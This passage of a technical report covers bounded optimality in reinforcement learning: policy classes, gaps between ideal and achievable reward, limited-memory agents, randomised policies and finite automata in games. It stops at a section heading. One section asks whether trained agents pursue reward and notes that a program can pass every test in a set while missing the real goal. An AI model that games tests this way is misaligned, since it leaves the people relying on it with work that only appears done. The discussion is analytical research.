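# Optimal behaviour under limits: what the best policy looks like for an agent with bounded memory, size or compute, and whether it pursues reward

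## What does "optimal" mean for an agent with limits?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents act, receive a numerical reward for the results, and adjust their behaviour to get more of it. Its theory defines the best possible behaviour for any given task, but real agents can rarely carry it out. A chess computer cannot search the game to its end, a robot cannot keep everything its camera has recorded, and a neural network of fixed size can compute only some of the rules that a mathematician could write down. Researchers who study bounded optimality therefore look for the best behaviour that a particular machine can produce. The idea became current in AI research in the mid-1980s.

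The best policy for an agent with limits is often something other than an approximation of the ideal policy. Knowing what it looks like also helps predict what kind of agent training is likely to produce. An agent that earns nearly as much reward as its limits allow might do so by working out where reward will come from, or by following rules that need little computation and happened to earn reward in the environments where it was trained.

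### Policies, reward and the unrestricted optimum

The environment is everything outside the agent, and at any moment it is in some state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's side as a loop in which the agent receives an observation, uses it to update an internal summary of what has happened so far, and picks an action based on that summary. The summary is called the agent state. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that gives the action or the probabilities of the possible actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number.

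What counts is reward over time. The usual measure is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Since chance usually plays some part in what happens, policies compete on their expected return, written V(π) and called the value of the policy.

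The unrestricted optimum, π\*, is the policy with the highest value among all possible policies. If the agent can see the full state, π\* needs only the current state. If part of the state is hidden, π\* may depend on everything the agent has observed. In both cases, the definition ignores how much computation it takes to choose an action, so a policy that needs a century to do so is as eligible as one that needs a second.

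### The policy class and the two gaps

An agent's policy class, Π, is the set of policies it can carry out with its architecture, memory and computing budget. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives the example of all policies that a certain neural network architecture can represent. In Li's setup, the learner must find a policy that performs almost as well as the best one in the class. "Agnostic" means doing this without assuming that Π contains π\*.

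The shortfall of a trained agent then splits into two parts. Write π_Π for the best-in-class policy and π̂ for the policy that training actually delivers:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V(π_Π)] + [V(π_Π) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is the representation gap, the reward lost because the class does not include the best unrestricted policy. The second is the training gap, the reward lost because training did not find the best policy the machine could have run.

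Suppose a fruit-picking robot sees fruit of four grades: green (1), good to eat (2 and 3) and rotten (4). The grades appear with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot earns 1 each time it picks a fruit of grade 2 or 3 or leaves one of grade 1 or 4, and 0 otherwise. The unrestricted optimum earns 1.0 per fruit. But this robot's controller can hold only one cut-off, so it has to pick everything on one side and leave everything on the other. Its best policy is to pick grades 2 and above, which is wrong only for rotten fruit and earns an average of 0.9 per fruit. The representation gap is therefore 0.1.

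Suppose training adjusts the rule one change at a time, either moving the cut-off by one grade or swapping the two sides, and keeps a change only if it raises the score. If training starts from "pick everything except grade 4", the score is 0.6. Picking grade 4 as well lowers it to 0.5, and either leaving out grade 3 or swapping the sides lowers it to 0.4. Training therefore stops at 0.6, with a training gap of 0.3, although the same controller can hold a better rule. A bigger controller would close the representation gap but might not reduce the training gap. Someone who sees only the final score of 0.6 cannot tell which gap is responsible.

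This report considers four kinds of limit. Limited memory restricts how much of its past an agent can act on. Limited network size and computing time restrict how complex a rule it can apply before it has to act. Limits on information restrict how finely its actions can depend on what it observes; psychologists who study human choice under such limits call their approach resource-rational analysis. An agent may also have a limited ability to keep learning once it is deployed, which matters a good deal if the world keeps changing.

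### Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian defined the idea formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They first distinguish the agent function from the agent program, since people often use "agent" for both. The agent function describes what the agent does at each instant by mapping every possible sequence of observations to an action. The agent program runs inside the agent on a machine M, one time step at a time. At each step, M takes the latest observation and the program's internal state, and outputs an action and a new internal state.

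The distinction matters because computation takes time. If a program has not finished its calculation when the step ends, the action for that step is null or a repeat of the last one. A program that takes ten hours to find a brilliant chess move therefore implements an agent function that does nothing for ten hours, which is a bad function even if the move is perfect.

For a given machine, the feasible functions are those that some program can produce on it:

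Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }.

This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if a program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if the program returns that output at the right moment.

To score agents, Russell and Subramanian take a utility function U over whole histories of the environment, and a set **E** of environments with a probability attached to each. The value V is the expected utility. (Their formal environments are deterministic, though they note that nothing important hangs on this.) A perfectly rational agent has the function

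f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f,

and a bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

In the terms used above, Feasible(M) is the policy class, f_opt is the unrestricted optimum, and the difference in value between f_opt and l_opt is the representation gap.

Chess shows how this compares with older notions of rationality. A perfectly rational player always immediately makes the move that maximises its expected points. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer can play this way under tournament rules. A calculatively rational player eventually chooses the move that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Such a program is easy to write because it can simply search every line of play to the end, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it will keep searching after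 its clock runs out.

Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality in 1971, tries to account for the time that thinking takes. For each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of calculations and move that fits the time limit. But choosing that combination is also a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem. Simple approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, still work well in practice.

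The economist Herbert Simon instead proposed satisficing, in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes many real decision-makers, but object that it gives no general prescription. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they kept the rest of the agent's design fixed, so nobody asked whether a different design would do better.

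Bounded optimality means choosing the best program that the machine can run. The number of possible programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory is 2 to the power of roughly 67 million. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament score. By definition, that program can run on the machine, even if nobody can describe it.

The best policy for a limited agent may look quite unlike the ideal. For example, when two unbounded players play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed, known number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. But Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. They count this as a bounded-optimality result that limits memory rather than speed.

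### Who holds the reward function?

Russell and Subramanian write that the utility function is external to the agent and its environment. This remark matters more for the question of reward-pursuit than any of their theorems. The utility function defines the designer's problem. Some agents may contain an explicit representation of it, "but this is by no means required". An agent is whatever produces the actions, and the best available program may be one that does no planning or reasoning.

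Murphy draws the boundary elsewhere. His small agent in a big world computes its rewards internally, by comparing its own state with a goal that it holds. Both pictures are legitimate, but they describe different quantities: the designer's reward, by which somebody judges the agent's performance, and an internal reward, which is whatever the agent itself tries to maximise, if anything. The two may coincide or differ. The fruit-picking robot has no internal reward, because its controller holds only a cut-off. So high performance by the designer's measure does not show that the agent represents that measure.

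### A worked example: rules against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian also construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple machine with a set of decision rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of the action it recommends. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order and, at the deadline, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed.

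If the deadline is known, the optimal agent runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount c, it runs only the rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

In the paper's example of an uncertain deadline, a machine has three rules: r₁ with quality 0.2 and a running time of 2 seconds, r₂ with 0.5 and 5 seconds, and r₃ with 0.7 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten seconds, and a signal announces it when it comes. If the machine runs all three rules in order, r₁ finishes at 2 seconds, r₂ at 7 and r₃ at 14, which is too late to count. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, in which case the machine acts on r₁, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, in which case it acts on r₂. The value of this program is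 therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation works for the other programs.

| Program | Rules finish at | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r₁, r₃ | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r₁, r₂ | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

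On this machine and with this deadline, the highest-quality rule, r₃, is worth 0.21 on its own, while the best programs are worth 0.25. Without a deadline, r₃ would be the obvious choice, and a designer who started from the ideal and then sped it up would probably keep it. Russell and Subramanian believe, but have not proved, that designs aimed at calculative rationality may generally be poor starting points for bounded optimality.

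The table also shows that the sequence r₁, r₂, which the paper calls optimal, only ties with r₂ alone. Running the quick, crude r₁ first provides a fallback worth 0.2 during the five seconds that the more careful r₂ runs, which adds 0.1. But it delays r₂ by two seconds, which loses 0.5 × 0.2, also 0.1. If r₁ took one second instead of two, the gain would stay at 0.1, the loss would fall to 0.05, and the sequence would beat r₂ alone with a score of 0.30.

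The sequence does win in a less artificial setting. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that reads the zip code on each letter before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 possible neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 units, whose accuracy rose with running time along the curve 1 − e^(−0.9t). At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent with no extra hardware. Its lead grew as arrival times became more variable. A range of responses, from quick and simple to slow and sophisticated, appears to be a good design for an agent that cannot know how long it has. However, the 7 per cent figure depends on the accuracy curve, which is an assumption.

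### How far the definition depends on the machine and the environment

The three rules also show how sensitive the optimum is to the deadline and the machine's speed. If the deadline can fall anywhere in the next twenty seconds instead of ten, r₂ alone is worth 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.375 and r₃ alone is worth 0.7 × 13/20 = 0.455, so a program that was optimal before is now much worse than the best one. Keeping the ten-second range and doubling the machine's speed gives the same numbers. "The optimal program" is therefore defined only for specified hardware and a specified set of environments, including how often each environment occurs.

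Russell and Subramanian partly remedy the dependence on hardware with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It accepts a program that is basically along the right lines and needs only a faster computer, much as complexity theory ignores constant factors in running time. A program qualifies if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine.

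They then build programs that qualify whatever the time pressure. Each one runs a series of programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units, one after another. With the three rules, this gives nothing, then r₁, then r₁ again, then r₃. On a machine four times faster, r₃ finishes after 2.75 seconds, well before the original machine would have completed r₁ and r₂, and the combined program is ahead at every moment. Simon's aspiration levels have a new use here, which is to determine when the combined program stops if no signal announces the deadline. The weak point is that the definition sets no limit on the constant k. A fourfold speed-up is modest, but the definition would also admit a program that needed a machine a million times faster. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge this, remarking that they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous.

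The dependence on environments has no comparable remedy. The designer has to supply the distribution of environments, and flaws in it can change which program is optimal. If the training environments leave out a situation that the agent will later meet, the bounded-optimal program for those environments need not handle it well. Using memory or time to handle it would even make a program rank lower if that reduced its score in the training environments.

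### Finding the program

The definition also doesn't provide a method for finding the optimum, though Russell and Subramanian give one for their sequences of rules. Their algorithm fills in a table step by step and finds the best sequence in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. They also bound the loss when a learning algorithm must first acquire the rules. If each learned rule comes within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are accurate to within ε_q, then with high probability the finished program falls short of the bounded optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the bound on this training gap is 0.04.

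This reassuring result rests on a restriction. Each letter in the mail sorter is a fresh problem, and what the machine does with one letter has no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning in general allows actions to change which situations arise later, and there the picture is worse. Li restates a "no free lunch" theorem: for some policy classes, finding a policy within ε of the best member takes a number of samples at least proportional to

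min{ Aᴴ, |Π|, |X|·A } / ε²,

where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, |Π| the number of policies in the class and |X| the number of states. With four actions and twenty steps, Aᴴ is already about a trillion. The bound holds even for a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action it likes. It is a worst case, of course, and real tasks have structure that the theorem does not assume.

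Guarantees are possible again when the problem has suitable structure. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) proves bounds for three policy-learning algorithms under two conditions. The first is that the policy class is convex, meaning that any blend of two policies in the class is also in the class. The second, variational gradient dominance, means roughly that if no small move towards another policy in the class would help, then no policy in the class is much better. The fruit-picking robot violates the first condition. A blend of "pick all but grade 4" and "pick from grade 2 up" has no single cut-off, so the controller cannot run it. If it could, training would have a smooth path from 0.6 to 0.9, because each step of the blend towards the better rule raises the reward.

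The two gaps can also interact. Li considers a learner that may ask an expert how good each action is. If the expert's own policy lies in the learner's class, a known algorithm learns efficiently. If it lies outside, the number of samples needed to find even the best policy in the class may have to grow at least in proportion to the class's spanning capacity, a measure of how wide a range of situations its policies can lead to.

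Russell and Subramanian presented only very simple agents. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach in larger spaces of programs, and thought the best designs might be "rather arcane". They also allowed that the framework might be found wanting. Three decades later, Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, still cites bounded optimality as a field that studies how agents should choose their computations. Nobody can compute l_opt for a large neural network, so the definition serves mainly as a standard that specifies what "as good as this machine can be" means and lets us ask which features such a program would have.

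### Telling reward-pursuit from a heuristic

One such feature is whether the program pursues reward. An agent engages in reward-pursuit if it chooses actions because it predicts that they will yield reward, however that reward is produced. It relies on an environment-specific heuristic if it follows a rule that uses few resources and earns reward in particular environments without predicting it. Whether trained agents pursue reward is disputed. Their training scores cannot settle the question, because the value V depends only on what the agent does in the environments that count towards it. Two programs that act alike in all of those environments get the same score, even if only one of them pursues reward.

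The natural way to test whether an agent predicts reward or follows familiar cues is to move the source of reward and leave the cues in place. Suppose an agent learned to find food in rooms where a green lamp always hung above the dispenser. We then move the dispenser to the opposite corner, in plain view, and leave the lamp where it was. An agent that predicts reward goes to the dispenser, while one with the rule "go to the green lamp" goes to the lamp and finds no food.

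Sunehag describes a similar case in programming. A program that only looks up stored answers can pass every test in a finite set and still give a wrong answer on an untested input. He states that every least-effort way of passing the tests will miss the real goal exactly when passing them takes less work than passing them and meeting the goal as well. He is writing about programs, but the same reasoning applies here. If following the lamp takes less computation than finding the food, and both earn the same reward in training, a shortage of computing time favours following the lamp.

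The lamp test works only if the agent can tell that the dispenser has moved. If it cannot see the far corner, a good predictor of reward would also head for the lamp, so the test cannot distinguish reward-pursuit from lamp-following. A single success is weak evidence of reward-pursuit, because the agent may be following another cue that moved with the food, such as the dispenser's shape or smell. The experimenter has to separate those cues from the reward too, and ideally add a route to reward that no training room contained. Even a wide range of successes is not conclusive. Sunehag points out that a table of many stored answers can help across a large family of tasks, while a short general method may help only in a narrow one. A large enough stock of heuristics can look much like reward-pursuit until someone finds a case it does not cover.

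The bounded-optimal program could be of either kind, and small changes in the environments can determine which. Suppose the dispenser stands away from the lamp in 5 per cent of training rooms. The lamp-follower misses the food in those rooms, so it earns 0.95 on average. A program that first looks for the food always finds it, but looking takes time and reduces its reward by 8 per cent, so it earns 0.92. If the machine has room for only one of the two, the lamp-follower is the best-in-class policy. If the share of such rooms rises to 10 per cent, the lamp-follower earns only 0.90, and the program that looks for the food is better.

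## What does the best policy look like when memory is limited?

An agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment can partly compensate by remembering what it has already seen. If its memory is too small, situations that require different actions look the same to it. The best policy it can carry out then often has features that an agent with unlimited memory never needs, such as choosing actions at random.

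### What an agent has to remember

The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent's observation y may fit several states of the environment. Taking action a in state s earns the reward r(s, a), and the probabilities of the next state and observation depend only on s and a.

An agent with unlimited memory can base its action on everything it has observed and done. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe a limited agent by the rule φ with which it updates its agent state z:

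z_{t+1} = φ(z_t, y_{t+1}, a_t).

The agent then chooses its action from z alone. The agent state can be the last four frames of a video game, or the current state of a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It can also be the belief state, which lists the probability of each environment state given the whole history. An agent can act as well from the belief state as from the whole history, but it needs a correct model of the environment to compute the belief state, and updating it can take a lot of computation.

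Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which some fixed, deterministic policy that looks only at the agent state z earns as much as the unrestricted optimum. For every history, z and the chosen action must predict both the expected reward and the next value of z as accurately as the full history and that action would.

An agent state that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but may be useless for predicting reward. A state can also predict the immediate reward but not which state comes next. Suppose a traffic signal cycles through green, amber, red and amber again, and a driver remembers only the current colour. On amber she knows the fine for crossing now, but she can't tell whether green or red comes next, so she doesn't know whether to get ready to move.

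### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), use a two-state example to show how much reward an agent can lose by lacking memory. The states, a and b, produce the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. In state a, the correct action is B, which gives a reward of +1 and moves the environment to b. In state b, the correct action is A, which gives +1 and moves it back to a. A wrong action gives −1 and leaves the state unchanged.

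With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would earn 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A deterministic agent without memory can only choose A every time or B every time. If it always chooses A and starts in b, it earns +1 once, moves to a, and earns −1 at every later step, for a return of 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8. If it starts in a, it earns −1 at every step, for a return of −10. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step is right half the time and earns 0 on average.

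With one bit of memory, the agent can store its last action and always do the opposite. This earns 10 if the first action is correct. If the first action is wrong, the agent loses 1 and the state doesn't change, so the opposite action is then correct and the return is −1 + 9 = 8.

| Policy | First action right | First action wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 | −9 |
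| Fair coin | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |
| Opposite of the last action | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The averages are for two equally likely starting states. Even an agent with perfect memory then earns only 9, because it can't tell where it is before its first action. The representation gap is therefore 18 for deterministic agents without memory, 9 for memoryless agents that can randomise, and zero for agents with one bit of memory. Singh and colleagues point out that these losses have no upper limit, because they grow in proportion to the payoffs.

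The single bit works because the last action reveals the state. The environment is always in a after A and in b after B. The bit therefore meets both of Sinha and Mahajan's conditions from the second step onwards. It fails the reward condition at the first step, when there is no last action to store, yet the agent still earns the maximum of 9. So the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The example also bears on whether a limited agent pursues reward. The bit holds enough information to predict the reward of either action, but the agent can follow the rule "do the opposite of last time" without predicting reward. This heuristic does as well as any policy can in this environment, but if the payoffs changed so that A was always correct, it would be wrong half the time.

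### When a coin helps and when a clock helps

A deterministic agent does badly here because its action keeps taking it to the state where that action is wrong. If it chooses A with probability p at every step, its long-run average reward per step is −(2p − 1)². This average is −1 when p is 0 or 1, and has its maximum of 0 when p is one half.

The same problem occurs in less artificial settings. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a maze in which two cells look alike to an agent that senses only the walls around it. If the agent always makes the same move in both cells, it loops and never reaches the reward, but it eventually gets there if it chooses randomly between east and west.

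Sinha and Mahajan sort the policies that use a given agent state by two features: whether they stay fixed over time, and whether they randomise. The best achievable returns stand in this order:

fixed deterministic ≤ fixed random ≤ time-varying random = time-varying deterministic ≤ full history.

The equality in the middle, which they believe to be new, means that randomising adds nothing once the rule may change from step to step. The two-state example shows why. Let p_t be the probability of choosing A at step t. From the second step onwards, the expected reward at step t is −(2p_{t−1} − 1)(2p_t − 1). If we hold the probabilities at all other steps constant, the total return is linear in p_t, so it is highest when p_t is 0 or 1. A fixed policy has to use the same p at every step, which puts the peak in the middle.

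However, a time-varying policy needs a clock, which is a form of memory. This is partly why Singh and colleagues choose not to search for time-varying policies. They argue that once we allow a clock, we may as well allow other kinds of memory, which might use the same capacity better.

In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) propose periodic policies as a compromise. A periodic policy cycles through L decision rules, so the agent needs a clock that counts only to L. They test the idea on an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions is correct. The correct action gives a reward of +1 and moves the agent one cell to the right, while the other gives −1 and sends it back to the first cell. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, and many cells share a colour. The cells where action 0 is correct lie further and further apart, so the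 correct sequence of actions never repeats.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the unrestricted optimum earns 10. The best fixed deterministic policy earns +1, +1 and −1 in an endless cycle, which comes to 4.02. An exhaustive search over periodic policies gave these returns:

| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

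A longer period is not always better. The best policy with period 6 does at least as well as the best with period 3, because a policy that repeats every three steps also repeats every six. But a three-step cycle does not fit into four steps, so the best policy with period 4 can do worse than the best with period 3. Sinha and Mahajan estimate by simulation that the best fixed random policy in this environment earns about the same as the best fixed deterministic one, whereas in the two-state example flipping a coin closed half of the gap. The best way for an agent to make up for missing memory therefore depends on the environment.

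### Best from which starting state?

When an agent can see the full state, one policy is best from every starting state. This no longer holds when states look alike. Suppose the two-state environment always starts in a. Action B is correct at the first step, so a coin slightly biased towards B beats a fair one. With x = 1 − 2p, the return from a is x − 9x², which peaks at about 0.03 when p ≈ 0.47. If the environment starts in b instead, the best p is about 0.53.

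The conflict is tiny here, but Singh and colleagues construct a case where it is large. Two states look the same to the agent. In one, action A leads to a payoff of 100 and B to −100, while in the other the payoffs are reversed. Always choosing A is best from the first state and always choosing B is best from the second, so no single policy is best from both.

Which policy is best in its class therefore depends on how often the agent starts in each state. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by their average reward per step instead. This average does not depend on the starting state if the agent eventually visits the states in the same proportions wherever it starts.

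### How much randomness is enough?

An agent without memory need not randomise over all its actions. Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that if at most k environment states fit a given observation, some optimal memoryless policy chooses among at most k actions when it receives that observation. If only one state fits, the agent can take the same action every time it receives that observation.

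In the proof, Montúfar and Rauh start from any policy and look for changes that do not lower the value of any state. For an observation that fits k states, this imposes k linear conditions on the action probabilities, one per state. They show that some set of action probabilities meets all k conditions with at most k of the probabilities above zero. Applying this to an optimal policy gives another optimal policy that uses at most k actions for that observation. The limit is useful when k is small, but if an observation fits thousands of states, k is far larger than the number of actions and the theorem rules nothing out.

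The theorem also does not identify the actions to randomise among, and these are not always the ones that would be right if the agent knew the state. Montúfar and colleagues give an example with two states that look alike. One action brings a large gain in the first and a large loss in the second, and another does the reverse. A third brings a moderate loss in both but leads to a state where every action brings a high reward. An agent that cannot tell the first two states apart may need the third action, although it would never choose it if it knew the state.

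In the earlier paper, Montúfar and colleagues also show how such bounds can help with training. The full set of memoryless policies for the maze has 30 adjustable parameters. They trained five families of policies, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 parameters, and repeated each run five times. The 23-parameter family learned best, and it could already represent a nearly optimal policy. Restricting the policy class reduced the training gap and added little or nothing to the representation gap, although this result comes from only one small maze.

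Results about agents without memory also apply to agents with a little memory. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that a finite memory can be treated as part of the environment, like a notepad that the agent reads and writes. For example, an agent with one bit of memory can be treated as a memoryless agent whose environment includes a one-bit notepad.

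### Finding the best small controller is hard

Finding the best policy can be hard even when limited memory leaves few to choose from. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, show this for a "blind" controller, which observes and remembers nothing. At every step, it picks an action using the same list of probabilities, one for each action. Finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

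The proof turns a standard NP-hard problem into a task for a blind controller. The problem is to find the size of the largest group of nodes that contains no two neighbours, in a network where every node has three neighbours. In the task, the agent names a node at each step and is penalised if it names the same node as last time or one of that node's neighbours. The best blind controller picks uniformly at random from the largest group. If the group has j nodes, the agent is penalised only when it repeats a node, which happens one time in j. Anyone who knows the lowest possible penalty rate can therefore work out the size of the largest group.

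Finding the best deterministic blind controller is trivial, because it is enough to try each action in turn. Allowing randomness can raise the best possible reward, but it makes the best policy much harder to find. Deterministic controllers that are not blind are also hard to optimise. Vlassis and colleagues list NP-hardness results for those that act on the latest observation and for those with a limited number of memory states.

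These results concern the difficulty of computation, unlike Li's lower bound on the number of samples a learner needs. The designer in Vlassis and colleagues' problem knows the environment perfectly, but the computation is still NP-hard, which means it is hard in the worst case. They identify one easy special case, where moving from any state to another is as likely as moving back, and the reward depends only on the state and is proportional to the probability of starting there. Some deterministic controller is then optimal. They leave open how hard it is to find a near-optimal random controller.

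Designers often start with a random policy and improve it in small steps until no small step helps, which guarantees only a local optimum. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, may converge to different policies depending on how the agent behaved while learning. So a small controller's representation gap can be easy to reduce in theory while its training gap remains.

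### Weighing evidence with a few memory states

Limited memory constrains an agent even when the hidden fact never changes and the agent only has to work out what it is. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the agent sees an endless series of tosses. With unlimited memory, it could count the heads and become practically certain which kind of coin it has. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) asked how well an agent can do with only m memory states.

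After each toss, the agent moves to a new memory state according to a fixed rule, which may involve chance, and each memory state has a guess about the coin. Hellman and Cover require a fixed rule because a machine whose rule changes over time needs an unlimited clock. Cover had already described such a machine, whose error falls to zero with only four memory states.

Let q₀ and q₁ be the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. For each possible observation, divide its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and let ρ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Unless the prior odds are too lopsided for so small a memory to overcome, the lowest achievable long-run error is

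P\* = [2√(q₀q₁ρ^{m−1}) − 1] / (ρ^{m−1} − 1).

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, this simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ^{(m−1)/2}). For the coin, the ratios are 1.5 and 1/1.5, so ρ = 2.25 and the error is 1/(1 + 1.5^{m−1}). Two memory states give an error of 0.40, which is no better than guessing from the last toss. Five states give 0.16 and ten give 0.025.

Here too, near-optimal agents generally have to randomise. Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, describes Hellman and Cover's machines for coin tosses as moving only between neighbouring memory states and randomising only in the two end states. With three states, for example, heads moves the agent up and tails moves it down, except that at the top, tails moves it down only with probability δ, and the bottom state works the same way. If δ = 1, the agent always moves and its error is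 0.37. With δ = 0.1 the error falls to 0.32, and as δ shrinks towards zero it approaches a limit of 0.31. The agent cannot reach the limit, because at δ = 0 it would get stuck at whichever end it reached first. Lowering δ improves accuracy but makes the agent slower to correct a mistake.

There is no general limit to how much memory an agent can save by randomising. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (1971), Hellman and Cover prove that for any number of memory states, there is a problem on which every deterministic rule of that size does little better than chance, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. But Hellman shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (1972) that for any given problem, a deterministic rule can make up for its lack of randomness with a fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory already is. Randomising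 therefore matters most when memory is very small.

The error formula contains only the most extreme likelihood ratios, so observations of middling strength do not affect the lowest achievable error. An agent can leave its memory unchanged when it sees weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence. Waiting does not increase its long-run error, because the series of observations never ends.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a related agent with finite memory that must choose between two actions when its signals end. This happens with a fixed probability in each period, so waiting is risky. The best protocol accounts for several habits that psychologists usually class as errors, including beliefs that are slow to change, confirmation bias and the polarisation of beliefs. The three-state machine shows how this can happen. In its top state, it disregards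 nine out of ten pieces of contrary evidence when δ = 0.1. This makes it more accurate, although it would seem stubborn compared with an agent that has unlimited memory.

### Cooperation between finite automata

In a game, limits on memory also change what each player can expect from the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both know they will play exactly 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. Round 99 then cannot affect what happens in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so neither cooperates in any round.

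A player has to count rounds to exploit a cooperative partner only in the last one. If the partner always cooperates, an automaton receives the same input every round, so it repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. In a 100-round game, it therefore needs at least 100 states to cooperate 99 times and then defect. A smaller automaton could exploit the partner only by defecting earlier, which would give the partner time to retaliate.

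Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), shows that cooperation remains possible even when the automata are allowed far more states than there are rounds. Such automata can count to 100, so an equilibrium has to use up their spare states, for example by requiring each player to reproduce a long, irregular pattern of moves. Neyman later generalised the result to any two-player game in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. As the number of rounds grows, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach the full range of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that give each at least what it could secure alone. This holds if the size limits on both automata are at least as large as the number of rounds and one of the limits grows more slowly than exponentially with that number.

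Two limited players can thus both earn more than two unlimited ones, without caring about each other or misunderstanding the rules. But this result assumes that players don't mind how many states they use, as long as they stay within the limit. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that players also prefer the smaller of two automata that earn the same. He finds that cooperation then cannot be the outcome, even if the game never ends. While both players cooperate, neither uses a state that serves only to punish defection, so each would rather drop it. Without the threat of punishment, the other player has no reason to keep cooperating.

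## When should a limited network store rules, and when should it plan?

A network of limited size can either store the right action for each situation or store a model of the environment and use it to plan each action. Stored actions take up parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, while planning takes computation at every decision.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions, each joined by road to four others. A table of the best first turn for every start and destination has about a million entries, but the robot can look up its turn in one step. It could instead store a map of the town's 2,000 roads, but it would then have to search the map before each trip, and the search may go through all 1,000 junctions. If the town closes a road, the robot can correct the map by deleting one entry, while a large part of the table may now be wrong. If the robot only drives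 from the depot to one address, though, storing the route takes less memory than storing the map.

Networks generalise, so they don't need a separate entry for every situation. The choice between storing rules and planning depends on how complicated the best policy is compared with the environment's dynamics, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action.

### Simple dynamics, complicated policy

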